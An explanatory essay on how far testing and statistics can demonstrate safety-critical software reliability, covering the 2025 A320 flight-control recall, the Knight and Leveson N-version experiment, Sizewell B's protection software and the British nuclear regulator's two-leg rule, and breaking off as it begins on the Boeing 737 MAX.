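On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. A notice from the French investigators, BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*,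 says the aircraft probably pitched down as control switched between two elevator aileron computers, which move the control surfaces for pitch and roll.

Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Radiation can change individual bits in a computer's memory, and software can protect against this by checking data before using it. According to Airbus's alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the weakness was in one type of flight-control computer running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure, which would be a catastrophic failure condition.

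EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders the same day, requiring airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight. Aircraft could still make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half the global A320 fleet, according to industry sources in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). The software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, but some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Within days, Airbus counted fewer than 100 aircraft that still needed the work, as reported in FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

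The orders came 29 days after the JetBlue flight, whereas the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective 11 months after the first overdose. Airbus had the data from the flight recorder, the regulators could stop the aircraft from flying, and the airlines had an earlier software version to go back to.

Nobody died, so the recall does not contradict what Bloomfield and Rushby say about accidents, but it does seriously qualify it, because a potentially catastrophic defect passed certification and reached thousands of aircraft. If the requirements included tolerating corrupted data and version L104 did not, verification failed. If they left out this kind of corruption, the recall fits the usual pattern of faulty requirements. Airbus has not said publicly which it was. The NTSB's account on NTSB Reports describes the software's design only as a possible contributing factor, and the investigation was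 still open.

A rough calculation shows that the numerical target would have been little help in deciding what to do. If 6,000 aircraft had each flown 3,000 hours with the faulty version, one event in 18 million hours would be a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The JetBlue passengers experienced roughly a major condition, and the rate is far below the limit for that category, but it is more than 50 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The true exposure may have been very different, and a single event is weak evidence of how often the worst case would occur. The regulators ordered the change without waiting for a better estimate.

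## How much reliability testing can demonstrate

No practical test could confirm that software meets aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. A short calculation shows why, and what testing can confirm instead.

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of r failures per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At one failure per 1,000 hours, the chance of running without a failure is 37% for 1,000 hours and 1% for 4,600 hours. If a program runs for 4,600 hours without a failure, either its failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours or it had luck that comes at most once in 100 such tests. Statisticians say that the test shows, with 99% confidence, that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours.

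For any confidence level c, the tester makes the test so long that a program with failure rate r would pass with a probability of only 1 − c:

e^(−rt) = 1 − c, which gives t = −ln(1 − c) ÷ r

At 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. At 95%, the factor is about 3.

| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Time for one copy at 99% | Time for 1,000 copies at 99% |
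|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 5,300 years | 5.3 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 526,000 years | 526 years |

If all 6,000 aircraft in the A320 recall flew 3,000 hours a year with the same software, confirming the aviation target in the last row would take about 256 years without a failure.

For a protection system, the tester counts demands instead of hours. Showing a probability of failure below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. That much testing is realistic, and engineers have done it for the protection software of Sizewell B, a British reactor.

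A program also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that fails at exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour has a 1% chance of passing the 460,000-hour test. One with a tenth of that failure rate has a 63% chance.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the tests match real use, that the testers notice every failure, that the software does not change and that its failure rate is constant. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn against simply plugging operating hours into it. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function because it has run for about 100 million hours without failing in that function. The formula requires only 46 million, but Ladkin and Littlewood don't see how anyone could show that the system will receive the same mix of inputs in its new use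 as in its old ones.

They insist that the operational profile be identical, because software can handle one input correctly and fail on a very similar one. For example, some programs have a debug mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The maker's records of normal use won't contain that combination, but if a new application occasionally produces it, the program will stop doing its job each time. More generally, if one real input in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, the software can pass every test and still fail on one input in 1,000. The developer may not even know what the software depends on. One developer assured assessors that its software did not use GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

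If testers miss half the failures at random, they have to test for twice as long to demonstrate the same reliability. But the failures they miss are often all of one kind. A program that checks the answers automatically, called a test oracle, may be based on the same misunderstanding as the software under test. It will then accept every wrong answer caused by that misunderstanding, however long the testing continues.

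A changed program may have a different failure rate, so the hours on the old version no longer count unless someone can show that the change did no harm. Repairing a fault found during a test can therefore mean starting the test again. A test can allow for one failure if it lasts 6.6 ÷ r hours instead of 4.6 ÷ r, but only if nobody repairs the program, and few people would leave a known dangerous fault in place.

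Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue against assuming a constant failure rate, because programs store information from earlier runs and depend on a changing environment. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020, it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and it fails the next day. Testing more copies would not have revealed the fault sooner. A thousand copies would have collected 35 million failure-free hours, enough to claim a failure rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and all of them would have failed on the same day.

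Daniels and Tudor conclude that many software reliability models deserve no confidence. Their examples show that the assumptions often fail, which Ladkin and Littlewood also accept, but not that the formula is wrong. The assumptions are more plausible for a simple shutdown system that starts afresh on each demand than for an operating system that runs for months.

### Butler and Finelli's case against the shortcuts

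Engineers have looked for ways to show very low failure rates without such long tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that none of them works. They considered a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours on average. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average to appear.

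Reliability-growth models are one possible shortcut. Programmers test a program, repair each fault they find and record how the failure rate falls. They then use the model to extend the trend and estimate the reliability of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. For a system that takes ten inputs a second, their target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the trend reaches it after 23 repairs. But programmers must find each fault before repairing it, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures are optimistic, since they assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

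Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove less and less of the risk. After 40 failures in a command and control system they examined, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70. A repair can also introduce a new and possibly worse fault, a possibility that most reliability growth models ignore.

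The testing time required depends heavily on how often the system receives an input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.1 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one with a single input a month. They set such slow systems aside because engineers don't usually class them as real-time systems, but the comparison shows why testing is much more useful for protection systems than for flight controls.

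Another possible shortcut is N-version programming, in which separate teams write, say, three versions of a program and the majority decides each output. If each version fails on one execution in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of executions. At one execution a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ system failures per hour. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

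Testing cannot establish that very reliable versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, engineers could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and then claim a rate more than 300 times too low. Experiments on less reliable programs can disprove independence for those programs, but they cannot establish it for very reliable ones.

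### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test of independence and reported it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program, part of an imaginary missile defence system, checked radar readings against 15 conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

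Each student got 15 sample inputs with the correct answers. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone millions of tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong or the program crashed.

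Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. On average, a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs failed independently, about a tenth of the number observed. Knight and Leveson tested whether chance could explain the excess and found that the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

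About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes gave wrong answers at the computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 cases where the second did. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

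Programs can fail together even if their programmers never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But they fail together on one in 100 of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason why failures are not independent.

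Knight and Leveson concluded only that the programs did not fail independently on this problem, and that engineers should not assume independence when they calculate the reliability of critical systems. They acknowledged that the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and that most of the programmers had little experience outside university.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), Avizienis describes N-version programming as a development process with rules to isolate the teams and requirements to make their programs diverse. He argued that Knight and Leveson had only measured their own casual way of writing programs. Critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions,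 in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a count of identical faults is irrelevant, because quite different faults had made programs fail on the same input in their own experiment. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested independence or published failure rates. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had tested independence with 20 programs and also rejected it.

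In response to the criticism that their process was casual, they replied that the students did their own testing in addition to the 200 tests, and that the students' programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They conceded that one of these comparisons might be unfair because the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and variables, which left less room for diversity than their own six-page specification.

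The reply is convincing on independence. A stricter process might still reduce joint failures, as the critics argued, but nobody had data to show it. The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. One of them, Mark Joseph, objected that if two versions give different wrong answers, the system can detect the disagreement and need not act on either. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is true of a system that must keep running, but some systems can stop safely. In a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs, for example, the signals turned red if the results differed.

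Combining dissimilar versions reduced failures even in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They report an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three programs, roughly 18 times lower than the 0.0007 for single programs. Their failure counts imply that the rate would have been more than 600 times lower if the programs had failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software, using 23 models, three programming languages and the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. Groups of three failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, so the benefit of grouping depended heavily on which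 programs were in the group.

Shape of Code calculates that the Pascal programs alone failed together on 426 inputs, compared with 6 expected if their failures were independent. The counts for Python and Rust were both 424, so the same small set of hard inputs probably caused failures in all three languages. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not attribute the shared faults they found in 1986 to the specification. Either way, using a different author or programming language gives little protection against a difficulty in the problem itself.

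### What prior evidence can add

Besides a program's test results, regulators know who wrote it, how they wrote it, and how similar products have performed. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use this knowledge to choose a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an assessor who starts with almost no opinion about a program's reliability, the chance of it surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has, so an even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the assessor would need 99,000 hours without a failure.

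An assessor who starts with a favourable opinion of the software can claim higher reliability, but the claim then rests mostly on that opinion rather than on the testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000. That person essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

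A good development process does not justify such a strong belief. If a company's method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the chance that the next product will also be reliable enough is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product falls short is still 1 in 12. Real evidence is usually weaker, since nobody has confirmed that the earlier products met such a strict target, and the new one may differ from them. Combining a good process with a long test helps, but Littlewood and Strigini do not expect a dramatic improvement.

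Littlewood and Strigini do not conclude that regulators should exempt software from numerical requirements. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they object to people who cite their work to defend aviation's approach to software. They would rather have assessors state how little confidence the evidence supports, so that society can decide whether to accept that risk, set a less strict requirement or keep the system out of use. They also deny having set a universal limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand. Faster computers have made much longer tests possible since 1993, although longer tests make doubts about the test oracle more important.

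### Conservative Bayesian bounds

Few experts can give a probability for every possible failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask an expert for only one statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005". They then assume the worst case consistent with that statement.

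If an expert is 99% sure that a system's probability of failure is at most 0.0005, the worst case before any tests is a 99% chance that the probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. The average is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0105. In general, if the expert has a doubt x about a claim that the probability is at most y, the safe figure is x + y − xy. The doubt usually accounts for most of this figure. To use a figure of 0.001, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the probability is at most 0.0001.

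Testing quickly improves this, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. After 50 demands without a failure, the safe figure in the first example falls from 0.0105 to 0.000573. But the figure never falls below 0.0005, however many more demands the system handles without failing, because the expert did not say how the remaining probability is spread below 0.0005.

The expert can also give a probability that the program has no faults. If the expert puts this at 90%, the paper's formula gives a safe figure below 0.00005 after roughly 350 demands. The classical method would need about 92,000 demands to show that figure with 99% confidence. Almost all of the difference comes from the expert's belief that the program is probably perfect, so a regulator should examine the grounds for that belief at least as carefully as the test results.

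*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may depend on one another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under the worst-case assumption, some claims can no longer be supported after a single failure, however many later tests succeed.

### A second channel that may be perfect

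Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a two-channel design that lets engineers multiply two probabilities despite Knight and Leveson's result, as *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. Channel A does the normal work and is too complex to be free of faults. Channel B only has to bring the system to a safe state if A fails dangerously, and is so simple that it may have no faults.

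For channel B, the assessor estimates the probability that the program contains any fault, rather than how often it fails. A program is either perfect or not, so its perfection does not vary with the difficulty of the input. The calculation assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most A's probability of failure multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

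The assessor could still be wrong about both channels for the same reason, such as a misunderstood requirement. The full formula therefore adds a probability C for common causes:

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

With C at 10⁻⁵ and the other two at 10⁻³, the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Common causes account for about 91% of it, so better testing of channel A would hardly change the result. The figure for channel B is hard to support. It implies that 999 of every 1,000 such programs are perfect, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects evidence of how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false. The method also works only for systems with a safe state that channel B can reach.

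### Where testing is practical

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers should estimate software reliability where they can, even roughly, because leaving it out can lead them to improve the wrong part. In its example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a separate component can cause the same accident alone. The mechanical part's failure rate is 10⁻² and the separate component's is 10⁻⁵. If analysts give the program an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, the separate component looks like the main danger. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, it and the mechanical part fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, assuming independence, which makes them ten times as likely to cause the accident as the separate component. The Therac-25 analysis hid the machine's dependence on its software in much the same way.

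Ashmore's own tests show how much more testing computers have made feasible. Showing a probability of failure below one in a million with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests. His team tested a control algorithm already in use and ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, including checking every answer. At that speed, a 32-core machine would finish the 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes.

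It could also test some small programs completely. A program whose input consists of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values has about 134 million possible inputs, which it could test in less than four hours. Testers then need no operational profile, because they have tried every input. They still need a correct oracle, test hardware that behaves like the real hardware, and a program that does not depend on earlier inputs. Even a complete test cannot show that the requirements were right.

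For software that runs continuously, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible. But if the software monitors a machine and only a few million inputs should make it shut the machine down, testers can try them all. They would also have to consider the danger of unnecessary shutdowns.

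## The Sizewell B reactor: a modest number checked by outsiders

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, was the first British reactor with a computerised system to shut it down when faults occur. The safety case required a failure rate of no more than once in 1,000 demands, a target that testing could feasibly check. Even so, the software drew years of public criticism, and its buyer put about as much effort into checking it as the supplier had into developing it.

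The buyer was Nuclear Electric, the state-owned company that built the reactor, and the supplier was the American firm Westinghouse. The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, could refuse to let Nuclear Electric load fuel. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) later reviewed the episode for the government's advisers on nuclear safety. The study group included an engineer from Nuclear Electric, and an inspector served as its technical secretary.

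### Two systems and one target

The primary protection system monitors quantities such as neutron flux and control rod positions. If it detects a fault, it drops the rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. It must then keep the reactor safe, because the fuel still gives off about 5% of the heat it produces at full power, or 174 megawatts at Sizewell B, according to TU Dortmund's *Verlässliche Systemsoftware* (2024).

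The system has four channels, called guardlines, and shuts the reactor down if at least two of them detect a fault. One broken channel therefore can't block a shutdown or cause an unnecessary one. If each channel had a 1% chance of being broken, independently of the others, three or more would be broken on only about four demands in a million. But all four channels run the same program, so voting doesn't protect against a mistake in the software.

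A secondary system with hard-wired circuits and no computers backs up the primary one. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

The safety case allowed the primary system a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ and the secondary system 10⁻⁴. If their failures are independent, both fail on 10⁻⁷ of demands. A fault that happens once in ten years and is covered by both systems would then go unprotected at a rate of 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸ per year. A fault that happens once in 10,000 years but is covered only by the computer-based primary system would go unprotected at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per year. In this example the rarer fault would go unprotected ten times as often, which helps explain why critics wanted Nuclear Electric to extend the secondary system.

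Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities ignores causes that could defeat both, such as a misunderstood requirement. If one demand in a million defeated both systems in this way, the probability of both failing would rise from 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, now the British regulator, Nuclear Electric's justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. Simple circuits share no software with the primary system, and engineers have a realistic chance of finding all the design mistakes in them.

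Two computerised systems would be much harder to justify. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex programs fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues suggest assuming that a second, different program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. Under that assumption, two programs that each have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would have a joint failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, instead of the 10⁻⁸ that multiplying the two probabilities gives.

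### The dispute over the software

In 1991, the inspectorate said the strictest figure it would consider for the software was 10⁻⁴ per demand. It judged that nobody could demonstrate 10⁻⁵ with the techniques then available. Even 10⁻⁴ depended on meeting every part of a "special case procedure". *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) explains this procedure from the regulator's side. The safety case eventually relied on 10⁻³, which is ten times less strict than 10⁻⁴.

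The inspectorate wanted a margin of this kind. It asked how unreliable the computers could be before the risk from the whole plant became intolerable, and then expected evidence that they were more reliable than that.

The special case procedure covered the whole life of the software. Nuclear Electric had to show that the requirements were correct, that the developers had followed accepted standards and a quality plan, that independent people had verified and validated the system, and that nobody could change it without proper control. It also had to arrange an independent assessment of the finished product. The inspectorate would not consent to operating the software without an acceptable safety case, as Hansard's *Sizewell B* records.

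In July 1992, the government's advisory committee worried that such complex software would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system did not cover every fault, according to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992). The inspectorate had also asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the secondary system as a "prudent" measure. Nuclear Electric denied that the system was inadequate.

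The British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, followed with an open letter in January 1993. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported that the society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. The society also found gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric's manager for control and instrumentation welcomed the suggestions but said the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

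He was right about that, since a target of 10⁻³ allows for some failures. But the answer did not address the rarer faults, for which the computers were the plant's only protection. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate told the society that its letter raised no safety issues that were not already being dealt with.

### How Nuclear Electric checked the program

The program had about 100,000 lines of code and roughly as much configuration data, which adapted it to the plant. A French train control system of the same period had about 20,000 lines. Nuclear Electric's assessors used different techniques from Westinghouse's and produced new evidence, so their work became a separate argument in the safety case.

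**Design review.** The requirements were written in structured English, with logic diagrams to make each function unambiguous. Reviewers can use such documents to trace a requirement through the design to the code and look for anything missing or added. Littlewood and colleagues write that evidence from Sizewell and from software experiments shows that experts can be very effective at finding faults by reading code, but that some kinds of fault are very hard to find this way.

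*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the next step, in which analysts examined the software with a tool called MALPAS. Static analysis examines code without running it. MALPAS can work out how a program's outputs depend on its inputs along each path through the code, and the analyst compares the result with the specification. As a made-up example, suppose the specification requires a shutdown at a pressure of 160 or more, but the programmer wrote "more than 160". A tester would notice the error only by trying exactly 160, but the analyst would see that the two formulas differ.

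The MALPAS tool reads only its own notation, so the analysts had to translate the program first, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. The tool is also designed for programs that do one thing at a time, and adapting it to simultaneous activities is very difficult.

**Comparing the source code with the installed program.** Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that the computer runs. A compiler error could put a fault into the reactor's software that no analysis of the source code would reveal. In 1992, Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric presented a paper on how to show that the source code was equivalent to the contents of the memory chips. ONR now expects such a check for the most important safety systems. One way is to turn the machine code back into a readable form and prove mathematically that it does the same thing as the source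 code. Boeing dealt with the same danger on the 777 by using several different compilers.

**Dynamic testing.** Finally, engineers ran the program on simulated reactor faults, which tested the hardware and software together. Each test took about five minutes on average because the test equipment had to feed in signals that changed as they would during a real fault.

The assessors, including the inspectorate, agreed that the software was good enough for the 10⁻³ figure, based on the development process, the analysis and the dynamic tests. Others accepted the figure but wanted more confidence in it. They thought Nuclear Electric should also have run a statistical test, with simulated demands chosen to match real ones in kind and frequency. Littlewood and colleagues found no agreed principle that could settle the disagreement.

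Showing with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. At five minutes each, the tests would have taken only about 16 days of machine time. Most of the effort goes into building the test equipment, working out which demands are realistic and deciding the correct response to each.

### What the checking cost

Littlewood and colleagues did not study costs in detail, but they call the exercise very expensive for the rather modest reliability the assessors accepted. In British defence projects, by comparison, independent assessment might take only a few percent of the development budget.

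Some of the expense came from the design. Westinghouse made the software highly configurable so that later plants could reuse it, which made it harder to understand and analyse. Analysts also did much of their work after the code was written, when it was harder to change in response to what they found. Littlewood and colleagues recommend simpler designs that separate the most critical functions from everything else. They also recommend that the company and the regulator agree early on what evidence will be enough.

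The effect on the schedule is less clear. In 1990, the plan was to load fuel in December 1993 (Hansard, 1990). In 1992, the reactor was due to start producing power in 1994, but it first supplied the grid in early 1995. Large construction projects slip for many reasons, so the software may have caused only part of the delay or none of it.

For this money and effort, Nuclear Electric got an agreed figure and an independent search for mistakes. The evidence that the search made the software much safer is weaker, because Littlewood and colleagues describe its findings only qualitatively. They also point out that the plant's design had so much redundancy that its overall risk was not very sensitive to the reliability of any one control system. Extending the hard-wired system, as the critics suggested, might have improved safety more for the rarer faults, but it would have added equipment with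 problems of its own.

Experience in Canada gave some reason to trust the computers. Reactors there had used computers for shutdown decisions since the early 1980s. In 288 computer-years of operation, every computer failure left the reactor protected, whereas about one in four failures in the conventional parts of the system was potentially unsafe. The computers failed safely mainly because they constantly checked themselves.

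Operating experience cannot confirm the figure for Sizewell B, because real demands on the system are too rare. Two demands a year for 30 years without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of failure per demand was below about 5%. EDF, the French-owned company that now runs the plant, must keep the case for its safety equipment up to date. ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review for Sizewell B* (2025) covers the latest full review.

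### The British rule and its two legs

The inspectorate's demands developed into a general rule that ONR applies to reactors and other nuclear plants. Anyone who claims that a computerised safety system fails less often than about three times in ten demands has to support the claim with two separate arguments, which ONR calls legs.

One leg, production excellence, requires the company to show that the developers followed current standards, worked under a quality management system and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system must validate it before it goes to the site. The company must compensate for any weaknesses in the development process with extra work that targets them.

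The other leg consists of independent confidence-building measures. A team independent of the suppliers checks the finished software, preferably using methods the suppliers did not use, and reviews the whole test programme. In slides for EDF, Kuball (2024) lists options including static analysis, black-box testing (which looks only at inputs and outputs), reviews of the development tools and records of earlier use.

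The legs also serve as a check on each other. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the company has to correct them, re-examine how the developers worked, look for similar mistakes elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. A long list of repaired faults counts partly against the software, because a process that let many faults through has probably let through others.

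ONR adjusts its expectations to the importance of the system. It links each class to the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508:

| Class of system | Development methods expected | Claim ONR will initially accept, per demand | Strictest claim with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

The figures are deliberately cautious. A company that follows SIL 4 methods throughout can still claim only 10⁻⁴ for a single computerised system, which is the least strict end of the SIL 4 range. If the plant needs higher reliability, ONR expects a simple hardware system as well. It may accept two different computerised systems instead, but only after a special examination of everything that could make both fail.

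ONR also warns its inspectors about companies that combine several weak claims. Three minor computer systems with a claim of 10⁻¹ each would appear to reduce the risk a thousandfold together, but they might share a fault, so ONR normally allows them a combined claim of only about 10⁻¹.

### Statistical testing as evidence

ONR highly recommends statistical testing, although it wants the case for the software to rest mainly on analysis and good engineering. The strictest claim it accepts, 10⁻⁴, is ten times stricter than the one for Sizewell B's software. Showing it with 99% confidence therefore requires ten times as many failure-free tests, about 46,000, which would take about 160 days at the speed of the Sizewell B test equipment. A claim of 10⁻⁵ would require ten times as many tests again, which would take more than four years.

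About 7,000 tests are enough for 50% confidence in the same figure. ONR accepts that confidence level for estimates of the risk from a whole plant, where analysts want the most realistic value for each part. It expects 95% to 99% confidence for judging the protection system itself.

Testers must match the operational profile and start every test with the system in the same state. ONR does not accept the method for systems that run continuously.

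Statistical tests can find faults that other methods miss. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* describes a trial on software that controlled a turret. The statistical tests found all the faults that conventional tests had already found, as well as others. This was only one program, and the university wrote the account to show the benefits of its own research. But the account also quotes an ONR inspector who called the research a major factor in the regulator's decision to recommend the method.

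### Dungeness B and Hinkley Point C

EDF has since used statistical testing at an older British plant, Dungeness B in Kent, where it needed to replace an obsolete computer system that processed data and raised alarms for the operators. Statistical tests formed part of the justification for the new system, which EDF's engineers described in a 2014 paper. This was a wider use of the method than Sizewell B's critics had proposed, because an alarm system informs people and does not itself shut the reactor down.

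Hinkley Point C, which EDF is building in Somerset, is the larger test of the rule. Its two reactors have a computerised protection system and a separate safety system without computers, and EDF Energy (2012) set out the two legs in its safety report years before the software was finished. By 2017, EDF planned to run 50,000 statistical tests on the final version of the software. If none failed, EDF could be 99% confident that the probability of failure was below about 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, just within ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴.

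EDF has also returned to MALPAS, the tool that analysts used at Sizewell B. In April 2020, the engineering firm Atkins won the contract to use it for an independent assessment of the protection software, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020). Atkins expected this to be the largest formal proof anyone had completed with MALPAS, and planned a trial analysis first to settle the methods. Atkins must finish the work before EDF can load any fuel.

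In March 2024, inspectors visited the test facility in Erlangen, Germany, where the supplier Framatome was running functional tests on the first version of the software. ONR (2024) described the second version as effectively the one that would be delivered to the site. That version matters most, because ONR normally counts independent checks only if they cover the final delivered product.

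## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification delegated to the manufacturer

Boeing's own employees did most of the checking of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, whereas at Sizewell B the buyer and the regulator spent years checking the supplier's software. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a software function called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. MCAS ran as programmed, but Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would react faster than they did, and Boeing did not redo the assessment after making MCAS more powerful.

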